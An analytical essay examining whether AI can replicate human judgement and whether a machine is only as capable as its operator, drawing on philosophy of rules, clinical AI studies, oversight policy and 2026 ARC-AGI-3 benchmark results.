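# Can artificial intelligence replicate human judgement, and is a machine only as capable as its operator?

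## Two claims about machines, judgement and operators

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do mental work, such as diagnosing an illness, marking an essay or spotting a fraudulent payment. Two claims about the limits of such machines recur in public debate, and doctors, teachers and executives often make them together. The first is that a machine cannot replicate human judgement. The second is that a machine is only as capable as its operator, so automation multiplies a person's competence rather than replacing it. These claims are distinct, and a finding that refutes one may not refute the other.

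### How people put the claims today

Ofri, a primary care physician in New York, makes the claim about judgement in *Why AI Can't Replace Your Doctor*, a New York Times essay from May 2026. She saw an 86-year-old patient across her waiting room and knew at once that she would admit him to hospital. After treating him for almost 25 years, she could tell that something in his breathing, or perhaps his face, had changed. She uses AI tools herself and likes them for outlining next steps, suggesting rarer diagnoses and writing appeals to insurers. But she objects that a tool given the man's age and list of illnesses assesses a statistical average of such men, while she assesses this particular man. She grants that the tool's treatment plan may be correct, but argues that someone must still decide how to make it work for him, or whether to treat him at all.

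Others base the claim on the brain. In *I would rather be judged by a robot*, Downes (2026) responds to an article in favour of AI judges which, by his account, says they have complete knowledge of the law and give verdicts that do not vary with the time of day. He argues that people sense many variables behind human conduct that they cannot name, that 86 billion neurons make this possible, and that AI systems are toys in comparison. But the number of neurons does not show whether people or machines give worse verdicts. *Another Bad Critique of AI, in the New York Times* (2026), a blog post, criticises an investment banker's essay for this kind of argument. The banker called judgement uniquely human and told two anecdotes, but never compared the machine's errors with those people make in business every day.

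Creel (2026) makes the claim about operators in *Faculty are right that AI output is mediocre. They’re wrong about why*. Creel, who teaches business law at Georgia College & State University, was answering colleagues who find their students' AI-assisted essays hollow. He agrees about the essays but calls this "a problem with the operator, not the tool". He argues that a mediocre student gets better prose, faster, but cannot see how far it falls short of excellent work. An expert specifies the argument and structure, lets the machine draft, and then edits the draft to a standard that only an expert can recognise. Creel's example is a widely read post by the political scientist Alexander Kustov, which an AI system generated from Kustov's notes and social media posts. Creel is sure that a novice's notes would not have produced that article. That may well be right, but he does not report testing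 it.

### One decision, taken apart

Judgement means reaching a verdict on a particular case when no stated rule settles it. This definition leaves open whether a machine can exercise judgement. Some definitions require more. Andrew Likierman, a former dean of London Business School, defines judgement as combining knowledge and experience with personal qualities to form an opinion or make a decision. If only a person can have personal qualities, his definition rules out machines without any test of what they can do.

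Suppose a man of 81 comes to an emergency department with a chest infection. Under the hospital's guideline, doctors add up points for age, breathing rate, blood pressure and one blood test, and send home anyone whose total falls below a cut-off. His total is below the cut-off, but his wife died three weeks ago, he has eaten little since, he lives alone, and he gives two different answers about which tablets he took this morning. He also badly wants to go home. The guideline covers none of this and has no rule for when to set it aside, so whatever the doctor decides will be a judgement.

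The doctor first has to see what matters. She asked about the missed meals because she noticed his loose collar, without a form to prompt her. In the Los Angeles Times' *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer* (2026), two physicians describe an AI symptom checker that flagged a retired teacher's heart rhythm and favoured an invasive procedure. In conversation, the teacher turned out to care most about avoiding a long recovery and staying fit to visit grandchildren, and medication with monitoring suited those goals better. "The AI wasn't wrong. It just didn't know what mattered," the physicians write. Their story leaves open what would have happened if someone had told the program about the grandchildren. The blog post on the banker's essay raises the same doubt, because the banker faulted a model for ignoring a feud between two chief executives without saying whether anyone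 had told it about the feud. *Heavy is the Head*, an essay on what people mean when they say that AI lacks judgement, lists missing context first and describes it as a technical problem that shrinks by the day. That is fair up to a point, but a doctor who types in the dead wife, the meals and the tablets has already picked out much of what matters, so the machine's answer depends partly on her judgement.

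Next she has to apply a standard, which here includes asking whether it fits. The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, whose commentary appears in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), point out that guidelines and trials lean towards the populations researchers studied. Real patients often fall outside those populations because they have several illnesses at once, difficult circumstances, or goals that differ from what the trial measured. In such cases, it is often good medicine to depart from the technically correct answer.

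She also weighs evidence, judging how likely he is to get worse at home, how likely a hospital bed is to confuse or weaken him, and how much the muddle over the tablets should count. Machines are already good at this. Slashdot's *In Real-World Test, an AI Model Did Better Than ER Doctors* (2026) reports a study in the journal Science in which a model diagnosed patients better than a large group of physicians did. The model worked from text alone, and the researchers stress that doctors at a bedside must also take in images, sounds and nonverbal cues. So the result applies to weighing evidence that someone has already written down, and hardly at all to noticing the collar.

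Finally, the doctor cares how things turn out for her patient, and she will have to answer for the result. These usually go together, but not always. A temporary doctor on her last shift may care a great deal and never hear of the case again, while a doctor who cares only about a lawsuit answers for the outcome without caring about the patient. Parsons and Rodman think that both change the decision itself. In their view, a clinician who expects to answer for a result weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences, and one who expects to see the patient again also considers which choice would preserve the relationship if it went badly.

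### Two meanings of "replicate"

Replicating the doctor's judgement can mean giving the same verdicts. Researchers can test this by having the machine decide several hundred patients' cases without seeing the doctors' decisions, then counting how often the two agree. Where later events show who was right, they can count correct decisions instead. This is a fairer test, because a machine that judged better than the doctors would also disagree with them.

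The word can also mean that the machine judges as a person does. Chakravarti (2026), who studies juries, defends this meaning for them in *AI is showing up in court cases*. She starts with the film *Mercy*, in which an AI judge gives the accused a guilt score of 97.5% and he must bring it down to 92% or die. She argues that such a court rests on a misunderstanding of what a verdict is, even if its scores are accurate. Jurors imagine themselves in the defendant's place and feel the gravity of possibly punishing an innocent person. They must also consider whether their doubt calls for more discussion or shows that the evidence is too thin, whereas a machine registers only the amount of doubt, not the kind. She draws on the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who distinguishes judgement from mere calculation, or "reckoning".

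Disputes about AI and judgement go wrong when the parties mean different things by "judgement". Agreement rates could not change Chakravarti's mind, because she does not claim that the machine would convict the wrong people. Parsons and Rodman take a similar position. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosing from written cases, but say that it cannot take over responsibility, however accurate it becomes. Ofri's position is mixed. She writes that an AI tool sees only an average patient, which implies that it will miss things, and a trial could prove her wrong. But she also says that the treatment plan might be correct and would still need a doctor, which fits the second meaning.

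### What an operator does with different machines

The operator is the person who sets a machine's task, supplies its inputs and uses or rejects its output. How much that involves depends on the machine.

People write the rules for a programmed machine in advance. The hospital's points system could run on a pocket calculator. The doctor enters four values and gets a total, which is the same for a professor of medicine as for a student if both enter the values correctly. The doctor needs skill to measure the values properly before the calculation and to decide afterwards whether to go by the total.

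A trained machine learns patterns from examples. Mafinyani (2026), in *Data*, describes two customers who buy the same laptop at the same price and the same till. One payment goes through and the other triggers a fraud query, because the system compares each purchase with that customer's recorded history. Nobody wrote a rule about laptops, but people chose which payments, places and devices to record and labelled past transactions as fraudulent or genuine, so human judgement (and human error) entered the system at an earlier stage.

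A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and its developers often train it further to follow instructions. Its operator writes a request in ordinary language, and the wording matters. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports an example from Isaac Kohane, a professor at Harvard Medical School, who gave GPT-4, a model now several generations old, the case of a short boy with low growth hormone and no clear cause. When Kohane asked it to take the view of a children's hormone specialist, it recommended treatment. When he asked it to take an insurer's view of the same patient, it produced a scientific rationale for refusing to pay. The University of Sydney (2026), which trains executives to use AI, compares such requests to delegating work to a colleague. It says that without context the result is shallow, and that it takes experience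 to notice.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. A language model would answer a question about the man with the chest infection, but an agent with access to the hospital's systems could read his record, order another blood test, book a nurse to visit him and send the discharge letter. The operator sets the goal and the permissions, and may see nothing more until the agent finishes. Mafinyani therefore argues that an agent that changes customer records or releases payments needs more than a chatbot that answers from approved documents: better evidence, permissions, a record others can audit, and a point at which a person takes over.

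Agents raise the question of autonomy, the range of decisions a machine may make and carry out without a person's approval. People grant autonomy, and it is separate from ability. A hospital could let a poor system discharge patients, or limit an excellent one to drafting letters.

### The ceiling claim and the amplifier claim

"Only as capable as its operator" combines two claims. The ceiling claim is that a machine's results cannot be better than its operator or maker could achieve or specify. It goes back to Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. One reader's comment under Creel's article comes close to it, comparing a language model to a calculator that mirrors the rules people gave it. The amplifier claim, which is weaker, is that a machine's results improve with its operator's skill. Creel mostly argues for this, but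 he also says that a novice's AI-assisted writing stays below average and an expert's comes out at the expert's own level, which sounds more like the ceiling claim.

A hypothetical example shows how the amplifier claim can hold when the ceiling claim fails. Suppose a new doctor working alone gets 50 out of 100 discharge decisions right, and an experienced colleague gets 75. With a machine's help, the new doctor gets 80 right and the colleague gets 90, because he gives the machine better information and catches more of its mistakes. Suppose also that the machine's makers are engineers who could neither make these decisions nor write rules for them. Both doctors now do better than they or the makers could unaided, so no one's unaided ability sets a ceiling, but the more skilled operator still gets the better result. The gap between the two doctors has shrunk from 25 to 10, so the amplifier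 claim does not imply Creel's further contention that AI widens the gap between novice and expert, which needs separate evidence.

Chess went through a period of this sort. In the 1990s the computer Deep Blue beat the best human player. Schneier (2025) recounts in *How to Define the Enduring Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* that, for some years afterwards, a good player with a good computer could beat either one alone. Later, a skilled partner no longer improved the computer's results, which suggests that the amplifier claim may hold for a given task only for a time.

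A medical trial provides evidence against the claim that a machine's ability is capped at its operator's. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes the trial, in which 70 American physicians worked through written cases. Those with conventional resources scored 75% on average. Physicians who consulted an AI system before forming their own view scored 85%, and those who consulted it afterwards scored 82%. The AI system alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either assisted group. The machine was evidently not limited to the level doctors reached without it. The averages do not show whether better doctors got more out of the AI, so they do not test the claim that it amplifies its operator's ability.

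### One policy, two reasons

People who hold either claim tend to recommend keeping a person in charge. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios, in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), that physicians "have to be in the loop". Governments are writing similar rules. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026), Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that a designated person be able to oversee, question and override a high-risk system. Teigland (2026), in *AI's biggest paradox comes down to what AI can't do*, argues both that only people can supply judgement and that firms lose AI's gains when they neglect their staff's skills. She is an executive at EY, which sells advice on this subject, so her support for both claims is weak evidence for them.

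Each claim gives a reason to involve a person, but they call for different kinds of people. If machines cannot judge, a person has to do the judging. Peter Klein, an economist whose argument appears in Baylor University's *AI and Human Judgment* (2026), thinks that AI decides well within goals that others have set but cannot choose the goals or bear responsibility, so he wants people who do bear it to make the final decisions. For the man with the chest infection, that means a doctor who will answer for sending him home. If instead a machine's results depend on its operator, the operator has to be competent, starting with how they describe the case to the machine. An accountable doctor who describes it badly would meet Klein's requirement and still get a poor answer. Malaysia's proposed right to human review, which the World Economic Forum also describes, tries to meet both concerns by requiring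 that the reviewer have the authority and the competence to overrule the machine.

Ezekiel Emanuel and Vinod Khosla reject the policy for much of medicine. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, they argue that AI alone is likely to give better care in cognitive tasks than doctors who use AI. Axios reports their view that keeping people in the loop may make outcomes worse. Khosla is a technology investor, and part of the argument is a forecast for 2030. If the forecast came true, an operator's skill would no longer improve the result in those tasks, but that would not address Parsons and Rodman's argument that a doctor should be responsible for the decision.

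In *Clinician in the loop*, published in the BMJ, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) describe a problem with their reason. A specialist scans a patient's thyroid and sees a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the output, the patient may undergo needless and harmful care. If she overrides it, she must document and justify her choice, and she faces liability if the tool proves right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude that "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for the safety of AI from its developers to doctors, and that patients cannot rely on it as a failsafe.

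## Whether judgement can be reduced to rules

The hospital guideline covers none of the facts that trouble the 81-year-old man's doctor. The hospital could add that doctors should ignore the score when a patient has inadequate support at home, but a doctor would then have to decide whether a neighbour who calls on Tuesdays counts as support. Defining "support" would raise further questions. If such questions never end, no rulebook can replace all of a doctor's judgement, and neither can a machine that only follows a rulebook.

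### The regress argument

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, A132–134/B171–174), Immanuel Kant defined judgement as the ability to tell whether a particular case falls under a rule. He argued that applying any rules for doing this would itself require judgement. He concluded that judgement is a talent that people can practise but cannot be taught. A doctor, judge or statesman, he observed, may know many excellent rules and still misapply them, because they lack either the talent or practice on examples.

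Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar point with an arithmetic example in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher asks a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil does so correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, believing that he is going on in the same way. The teacher can rephrase the rule, but the pupil may take the new words in an unexpected way too. Wittgenstein concluded that understanding a rule cannot always mean interpreting it, and that at some point a person with the right training just goes on correctly.

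Together the two passages yield this argument:

1. A rule is general, and the cases it covers are particular.
2. To apply a rule, someone must settle whether the case at hand falls under it.
3. Either a further rule settles this, or the person settles it without one.
4. A further rule is general too, so the same question arises about it.
5. Nobody can work through an endless series of rules before acting.
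6. So anyone who succeeds in applying a rule has at some point settled whether a case falls under it without the help of another rule.

Kant calls the last step judgement. His sense of the word covers easy cases as well as those that no stated rule settles. The argument does not involve machines, so concluding that they cannot judge requires the further premise that a machine only follows rules someone has stated.

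The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example in a 1958 article and again in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule forbids vehicles in a park. It plainly excludes a family car, but Hart asked about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Suppose the council defines a vehicle as a machine with wheels that carries a person. This allows toy cars but excludes wheelchairs, and it is unclear whether a pram is a machine. If the council then defines a machine as something with a motor, prams and ordinary bicycles are allowed, however fast the bicycles are ridden, but electric wheelchairs are not. If it exempts medical equipment, it must decide whether that includes a mobility scooter hired by a tourist with sore feet. Each amendment settles some cases but introduces another general term. Hart made the same point about the principles lawyers use to interpret statutes, which reduce uncertainty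 but cannot remove it because their own terms need interpreting.

Hart did not think that this made rules useless. He held that a general word has a core of settled meaning, with doubtful cases around it, and a lorry is clearly a vehicle that the warden should turn back. Lon Fuller, who replied to him in 1958, doubted that even the core was settled. He imagined veterans who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is not clear that the rule should keep it out. Fuller's example suggests that people consider the purpose of a rule even when its words seem plain. Still, the regress argument doesn't show how often rules fail to settle a case. A rulebook might deal correctly with 95 cases in 100 and leave five to a person, and a hospital might reasonably accept that.

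### Seeing what is relevant

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned this kind of argument against the AI programs of the time, which stored facts as separate statements and used rules to search and combine them. When someone bets on a horse race, the horse's age, past results and jockey usually matter. But it may also matter that the horse is allergic to a plant growing beside the track, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. No list of such facts is complete, and almost all of them are irrelevant to almost every race.

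A program with a large store of facts therefore needs a way to pick out the relevant ones. Its programmers could write rules of relevance, but what is relevant depends on the situation, and the program must already have picked out the relevant facts to recognise the situation. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this circle because their bodies, needs and practised skills make some things stand out from the start, so they do not begin with a store of neutral facts. On his account, the patient's loose collar stood out to the doctor as important without her having to check his clothes against a list.

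In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart added an account of how people acquire skill. Beginners follow explicit rules, such as changing gear at a given speed, while experts respond to the whole situation and often cannot state any rule that would reproduce what they do. Many experts describe themselves this way, but an expert whose brain ran a very fast unconscious search would give the same description, so these reports do not rule out such a search.

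Programmers met a related difficulty, the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Suppose a program keeps a patient's record as logical statements, and a nurse moves the patient from the emergency department to a ward. One rule changes his location, but the program can't infer from that rule that his age and allergies are unchanged or that he is still a widower. The programmers could write a separate statement for each fact that each action leaves unchanged, but with 100 actions and 1,000 facts that could mean 100,000 statements. A shorter way is to assume that everything stays the same unless a rule changes it, and by the 1990s logicians had found sound ways to do this for well-defined problems.

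That assumption works only if someone has written down the changes that matter. Moving a muddled old man at night may make him more confused, and his tablets may stay behind in his coat pocket. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated this wider problem in 1984 with a story about robots. A robot's spare battery sits on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build another robot that works out the side effects of each action before taking it, but the bomb goes off while it is still proving that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. They then build one that sorts relevant effects from irrelevant ones. It stands still while it adds thousands of effects to the list of those it should ignore.

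Dreyfus was largely right about programs of this design, which never acquired anything like common sense. His argument is weaker against the claim that machines can reach the same verdicts by other means. The chess computer Deep Blue found good moves by examining around 200 million positions a second, which no human player does. Chess suits this method because everything relevant to the next move is on the board.

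### Turing's reply

The mathematician Alan Turing answered a version of the argument two decades before Dreyfus's book. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he discussed what he called the argument from informality of behaviour, which begins from the claim that nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every possible circumstance. For example, a driver stops at a red light and goes at a green one, but a fault might make both appear together. Stopping is probably safest, though it may cause difficulty later. Turing was inclined to agree that a complete set of such rules is impossible.

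Turing rejected the following argument: if each person had a definite set of rules of conduct, people would be no better than machines; there are no such rules; so people cannot be machines. This is a fallacy, just as it would be to conclude that a street is dry because it has not rained, when someone may have washed it. Turing thought the mistake was easy to miss because people confuse rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are instructions that a person can be aware of and act on, such as stopping at red lights. Laws of behaviour are regularities in what a body does, such as a man squeaking when someone pinches him. Human conduct may follow such laws even if there is no complete rulebook for it. Scientific observation is the only way to look for these laws, and Turing could think of no circumstances in which we could say that we had "searched enough".

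As a small demonstration, Turing had written a program for the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another. He defied anyone to predict the next output from the earlier ones. Although the program followed exact laws, an observer would have found no sign of them.

Dreyfus accepted Turing's distinction but thought it gave little help to AI. Planets obey the laws of physics without solving equations as they go round the sun. In the same way, a brain might obey physical laws without following any program that a researcher could write down in terms of facts and goals. A computer might then have to simulate the brain's physics to copy its behaviour, which could be hopelessly slow. This is a serious engineering objection, but in making it Dreyfus concedes that the regress does not prove impossibility, since researchers would have to find out by trying whether a workable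 method exists.

### Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

Turing held that no amount of searching could rule out laws of human behaviour. J. R. Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, thought mathematical logic could show, without any search, that people are not machines. He presented the argument in 1959 and published it in 1961 as *Minds, Machines and Gödel*. It concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of proof so exact that a machine could check every proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial.

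1. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, a sentence G that F cannot prove.
2. G is equivalent to the claim that F contains no proof of G. So if F is consistent, G is true.
3. Whatever a given machine can prove, some formal system can prove, and nothing more.
4. Suppose that a human mathematician is a machine and that F is the system for that machine.
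5. Then the mathematician cannot prove G.
6. But the mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
7. So the mathematician is not that machine. The same reasoning works for every other machine, so the mathematician is not a machine at all.

The argument is weakest where it claims that the mathematician can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So if the mathematician is the machine in question, she cannot prove her own consistency and has no advantage over it. Hilary Putnam published this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared in print.

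Lucas answered that people are consistent in the way that matters, because they give up a belief when they discover a contradiction, whereas an inconsistent system can prove anything. But people who correct the contradictions they find may still have others they haven't noticed. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he thought were evident, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 and pointed out that they led to a contradiction. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that Lucas could show at most that if we are machines, we cannot know which ones. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, later revived Lucas's argument, but most logicians have sided with the critics.

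Even if the argument from Gödel's theorem succeeded, it would have little to do with deciding whether to discharge a patient. The theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, but a machine can still make good guesses. A machine that is sometimes wrong, as doctors are, also need not correspond to a consistent system, so the theorem may not apply to it.

### What learning from examples changes

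Hart's council could put a camera at the park gate instead of writing a definition. Suppose the wardens label 10,000 photographs of things they have let in or turned away. These can be used to train a neural network, a program that converts an input into an output using adjustable numbers, often many millions of them. At first its outputs are no better than chance. A training procedure compares each output with the wardens' label and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the network might give a delivery van a 97% chance of being forbidden, a pram 2%, and a mobility scooter of the kind the wardens disagreed about 55%. No one has written a definition of a vehicle into the program, and the wardens may not be able to agree on one.

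The network still follows rules in the sense that the computer multiplies and adds as its program directs, but this arithmetic takes no judgement, because each state of the circuits causes the next. The regress begins when someone has to decide whether a thing falls under a general word such as "vehicle", and no line of the program contains that word. In Turing's terms, the network has laws of behaviour without having rules of conduct. The regress argument is therefore much stronger against rulebooks than against learning. Kant and Wittgenstein themselves looked to practice, examples and training where rules were not enough. The premise that machines only follow stated rules is false of a trained machine, though none of this shows that it judges as a person does. Language models can likewise apply a standard such as "reasonable care" without a definition, and how well they do so has to be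 tested by experiment.

Wittgenstein's pupil illustrates a problem for learning from examples too, though. The pupil's answers up to 1000 fit both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". The wardens' photographs may likewise fit several patterns. If everything they turned away was large, had a motor and carried a number plate, the network may have come to depend on any of these features. Its answers would match the wardens' on all 10,000 photographs but might differ on the first electric cargo bicycle. People also have to generalise from limited examples, but they tend to do so in similar ways because they share bodies, purposes and an upbringing with whoever made the rule. Dreyfus raised this objection to neural networks in 1992, in a new introduction to his book. He thought a network would need much of the human way of life before it could generalise as people do.

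So a doubt about unfamiliar situations remains. Unlike the regress argument, it is a testable prediction that trained machines will do badly in situations that differ from their training examples.

### A test without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test built for roughly this purpose by the ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded. The test has 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so the player cannot rely on knowing, for example, that a key opens a door. They draw only on ideas that the foundation regards as basic to human thought, such as that objects persist, fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. Later levels combine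 what the player learned on earlier ones.

The foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco to try the games. Ten people attempted each game, and it went into the test only if at least two of them completed every level at first sight. When the foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the environments, it means that each game met this threshold, not that every person solved every game. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. To keep out games that a player could win by luck, the designers also required that random moves complete a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

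A machine scores higher if it finishes a level in fewer actions. If a fairly good human player needs *h* actions and the machine needs *a*, the machine's score for that level is (*h*/*a*)², with a cap on the credit for beating the human figure. A machine that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that reasoning between moves does not affect the score, so a machine may calculate at length before each action. An ordinary person scores below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones.

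When the test came out in March 2026, the best score by any leading model was 0.50%, so the doubt about unfamiliar situations looked well supported at that point. The foundation had also tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a strategy that researchers had built by hand using a few of the public games. With this strategy, the model scored 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored zero with or without the strategy. This result supported the regress argument's complaint about rulebooks, because instructions that people wrote with some games in mind did not help in a different one.

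By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that shows the model each frame of the game, passes on its moves and determines how much of its earlier work it can still use. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it grows too long.

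OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and also dropped the oldest moves once the record reached 175,000 characters. The model scored 13.3% on the public games under those conditions, and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score. But Chollet, whose response appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, accepted settings of this kind if they are general, open to all users and clearly reported, and ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test.

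The two harnesses suit different comparisons. Under the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives these figures to correct the outlet's own coverage. Many reports instead set Astra's 99.9%, from the other harness, beside Sol's official 7.8%. The higher Astra figure seems fairer for a comparison with people, since human testers didn't have to forget their reasoning after each move. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

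*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a short news report from December, gives later results secondhand. It reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led under the Standard harness and that two other models showed the same wide gap between harnesses.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | not given | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | not given | The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* |
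| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | not given | Faisal |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |

These scores refute any general claim that machines fail when nobody has given them instructions. But the games may no longer have been fully unfamiliar, because the developers of recent models have known the format since the test came out and could have trained on similar puzzles. The Decoder reports a check by Guanghan Ning, who keeps a private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 improved much less on his games than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on one game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on this type of game, though his test cannot show what Anthropic trained on, and it predates Astra.

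A deeper reason to treat the games as only partial evidence about practical judgement is that each has a complete rulebook, the program that runs it, and the player's job is to work out what that program contains. Astra did this impressively. According to ARC Prize, it invented a compact notation for each game to record where the objects were, how they affected one another and which moves to make next. In doing so, it wrote out rules that nobody had given it. But no hidden program settles whether the veterans may put their truck in Hart's park. A warden could learn everything about the truck and still have to decide whether to allow it.

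Dreyfus's problem also arises only in a mild form in the games. Whatever matters is somewhere among 4,096 coloured cells, whereas the doctor had to notice a collar that was on nobody's list of things to look at. The player learns at once when a level is complete and can restart it after a mistake. The doctor may hear nothing for a week, and she cannot both send the man home and keep him in to see which works better. The rules of a game also define winning as finishing the level, but the man with the chest infection badly wants to go home, and his doctor has to decide how much that should count against the risk that he will get worse there.

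## Whether judging requires commitment and responsibility

The doctor treating the man with the chest infection wants things to go well for him. Brian Cantwell Smith thought that nobody can judge without some such concern, and that no machine has it. His argument applies as much to machines that learn from examples as to those that follow a rulebook, so the fact that machines can learn does not rebut it, though it does rebut the regress argument.

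### Smith's argument

Smith, who designed a programming language in the 1980s and later held a chair in AI at the University of Toronto, made the argument in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He took the word "reckoning" from Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in the 17th century that reason is nothing but reckoning. For Smith, a system reckons when it manipulates symbols that people can interpret, without understanding what they are about. A hospital computer reckons when it stores the words "lives alone" and raises a risk score. Smith defined judgement in *Reckoning and Judgment*, the summary of a talk on the book, as dispassionate, deliberative thought that is grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action and suits the situation.

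Smith's explanation of why thinking well about something takes ethical commitment starts from what it takes to think about a thing at all. Keer (2022), in *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, quotes Smith's example of a computer that copies a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before the copying starts, a trickster swaps the stick. The computer copies the file to the trickster's stick and cannot detect the swap, because it has only the description "whatever is in slot A". In the same way, a hospital system instructed to discharge the patient in bed 4 would discharge whoever was lying there. A nurse has a particular man in mind, so if she found a stranger in the bed, she would go to look for him.

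A programmer could make the computer check the stick's serial number, and a cleverer trickster could copy the number. But a good enough copy would fool a person too, so the example must be about more than detecting the swap. A person who is fooled still believes that one particular stick is theirs, and will change their mind about which one when they learn the truth. Smith says such a person "defers" to the world.

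In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, Smith imagines seeing a cup of coffee leap two inches into the air. He would not believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked, that someone had jostled the desk or that there was an earthquake, and would try to find out which. If no explanation worked, he might have to question the concepts he was using to describe the scene. Smith thinks a system will do this reliably only if it cares whether its picture of the world is true, and that it must also be vulnerable to the world, so that something is at stake for it.

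The weak point in Smith's argument is the link between checking and caring. A ward monitor can reject a body temperature of 60°C, take another reading and report a faulty sensor without anyone supposing that it cares. Smith could reply that a programmer foresaw this fault, whereas judgement has to cope with faults that nobody foresaw. That is fair, but researchers could test whether a machine copes with unforeseen faults much more easily than they could test whether the outcome matters to it. Keer, who is sympathetic to the book, has a related difficulty, because she cannot always tell whether Smith is describing a definite mechanism or leaving room for a theory not yet written.

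Smith argued that no existing or proposed approach to AI would produce genuine intelligence, but he did not claim that only people can judge. Schrier (2021), in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, points out that Smith was sympathetic to materialist theories of mind and allowed that a machine might one day be genuinely intelligent.

### Haugeland and the pet rat

Smith dedicated the book to the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in his 1979 essay "Understanding Natural Language" that computers "don't give a damn". Haugeland also traced the computational view of thought to Hobbes's line about reckoning. Unlike Smith, he argued from particular sentences he thought a machine would get wrong.

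Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes on the essay, retells Haugeland's best-known example. A friend of his kept a white rat that followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened it, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. "Very sheepishly", she let down her jeans and pulled out the rat, and passers-by applauded. A translator working into German has to choose between words for "sheepish" that suggest being simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland argued that choosing correctly requires seeing that the incident was embarrassing, and that only a being with a sense of self that events can compromise can understand embarrassment.

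This was a prediction about what machines would be able to do, and it has not held up well. Current language models usually choose a word such as *verlegen* (embarrassed) and can explain the choice. Either they have a sense of self, which Haugeland's followers would deny, or a translator can pick the right word without one. His followers can still say that a model produces the right word without understanding the story, but then they are no longer pointing to a mistake that machines make.

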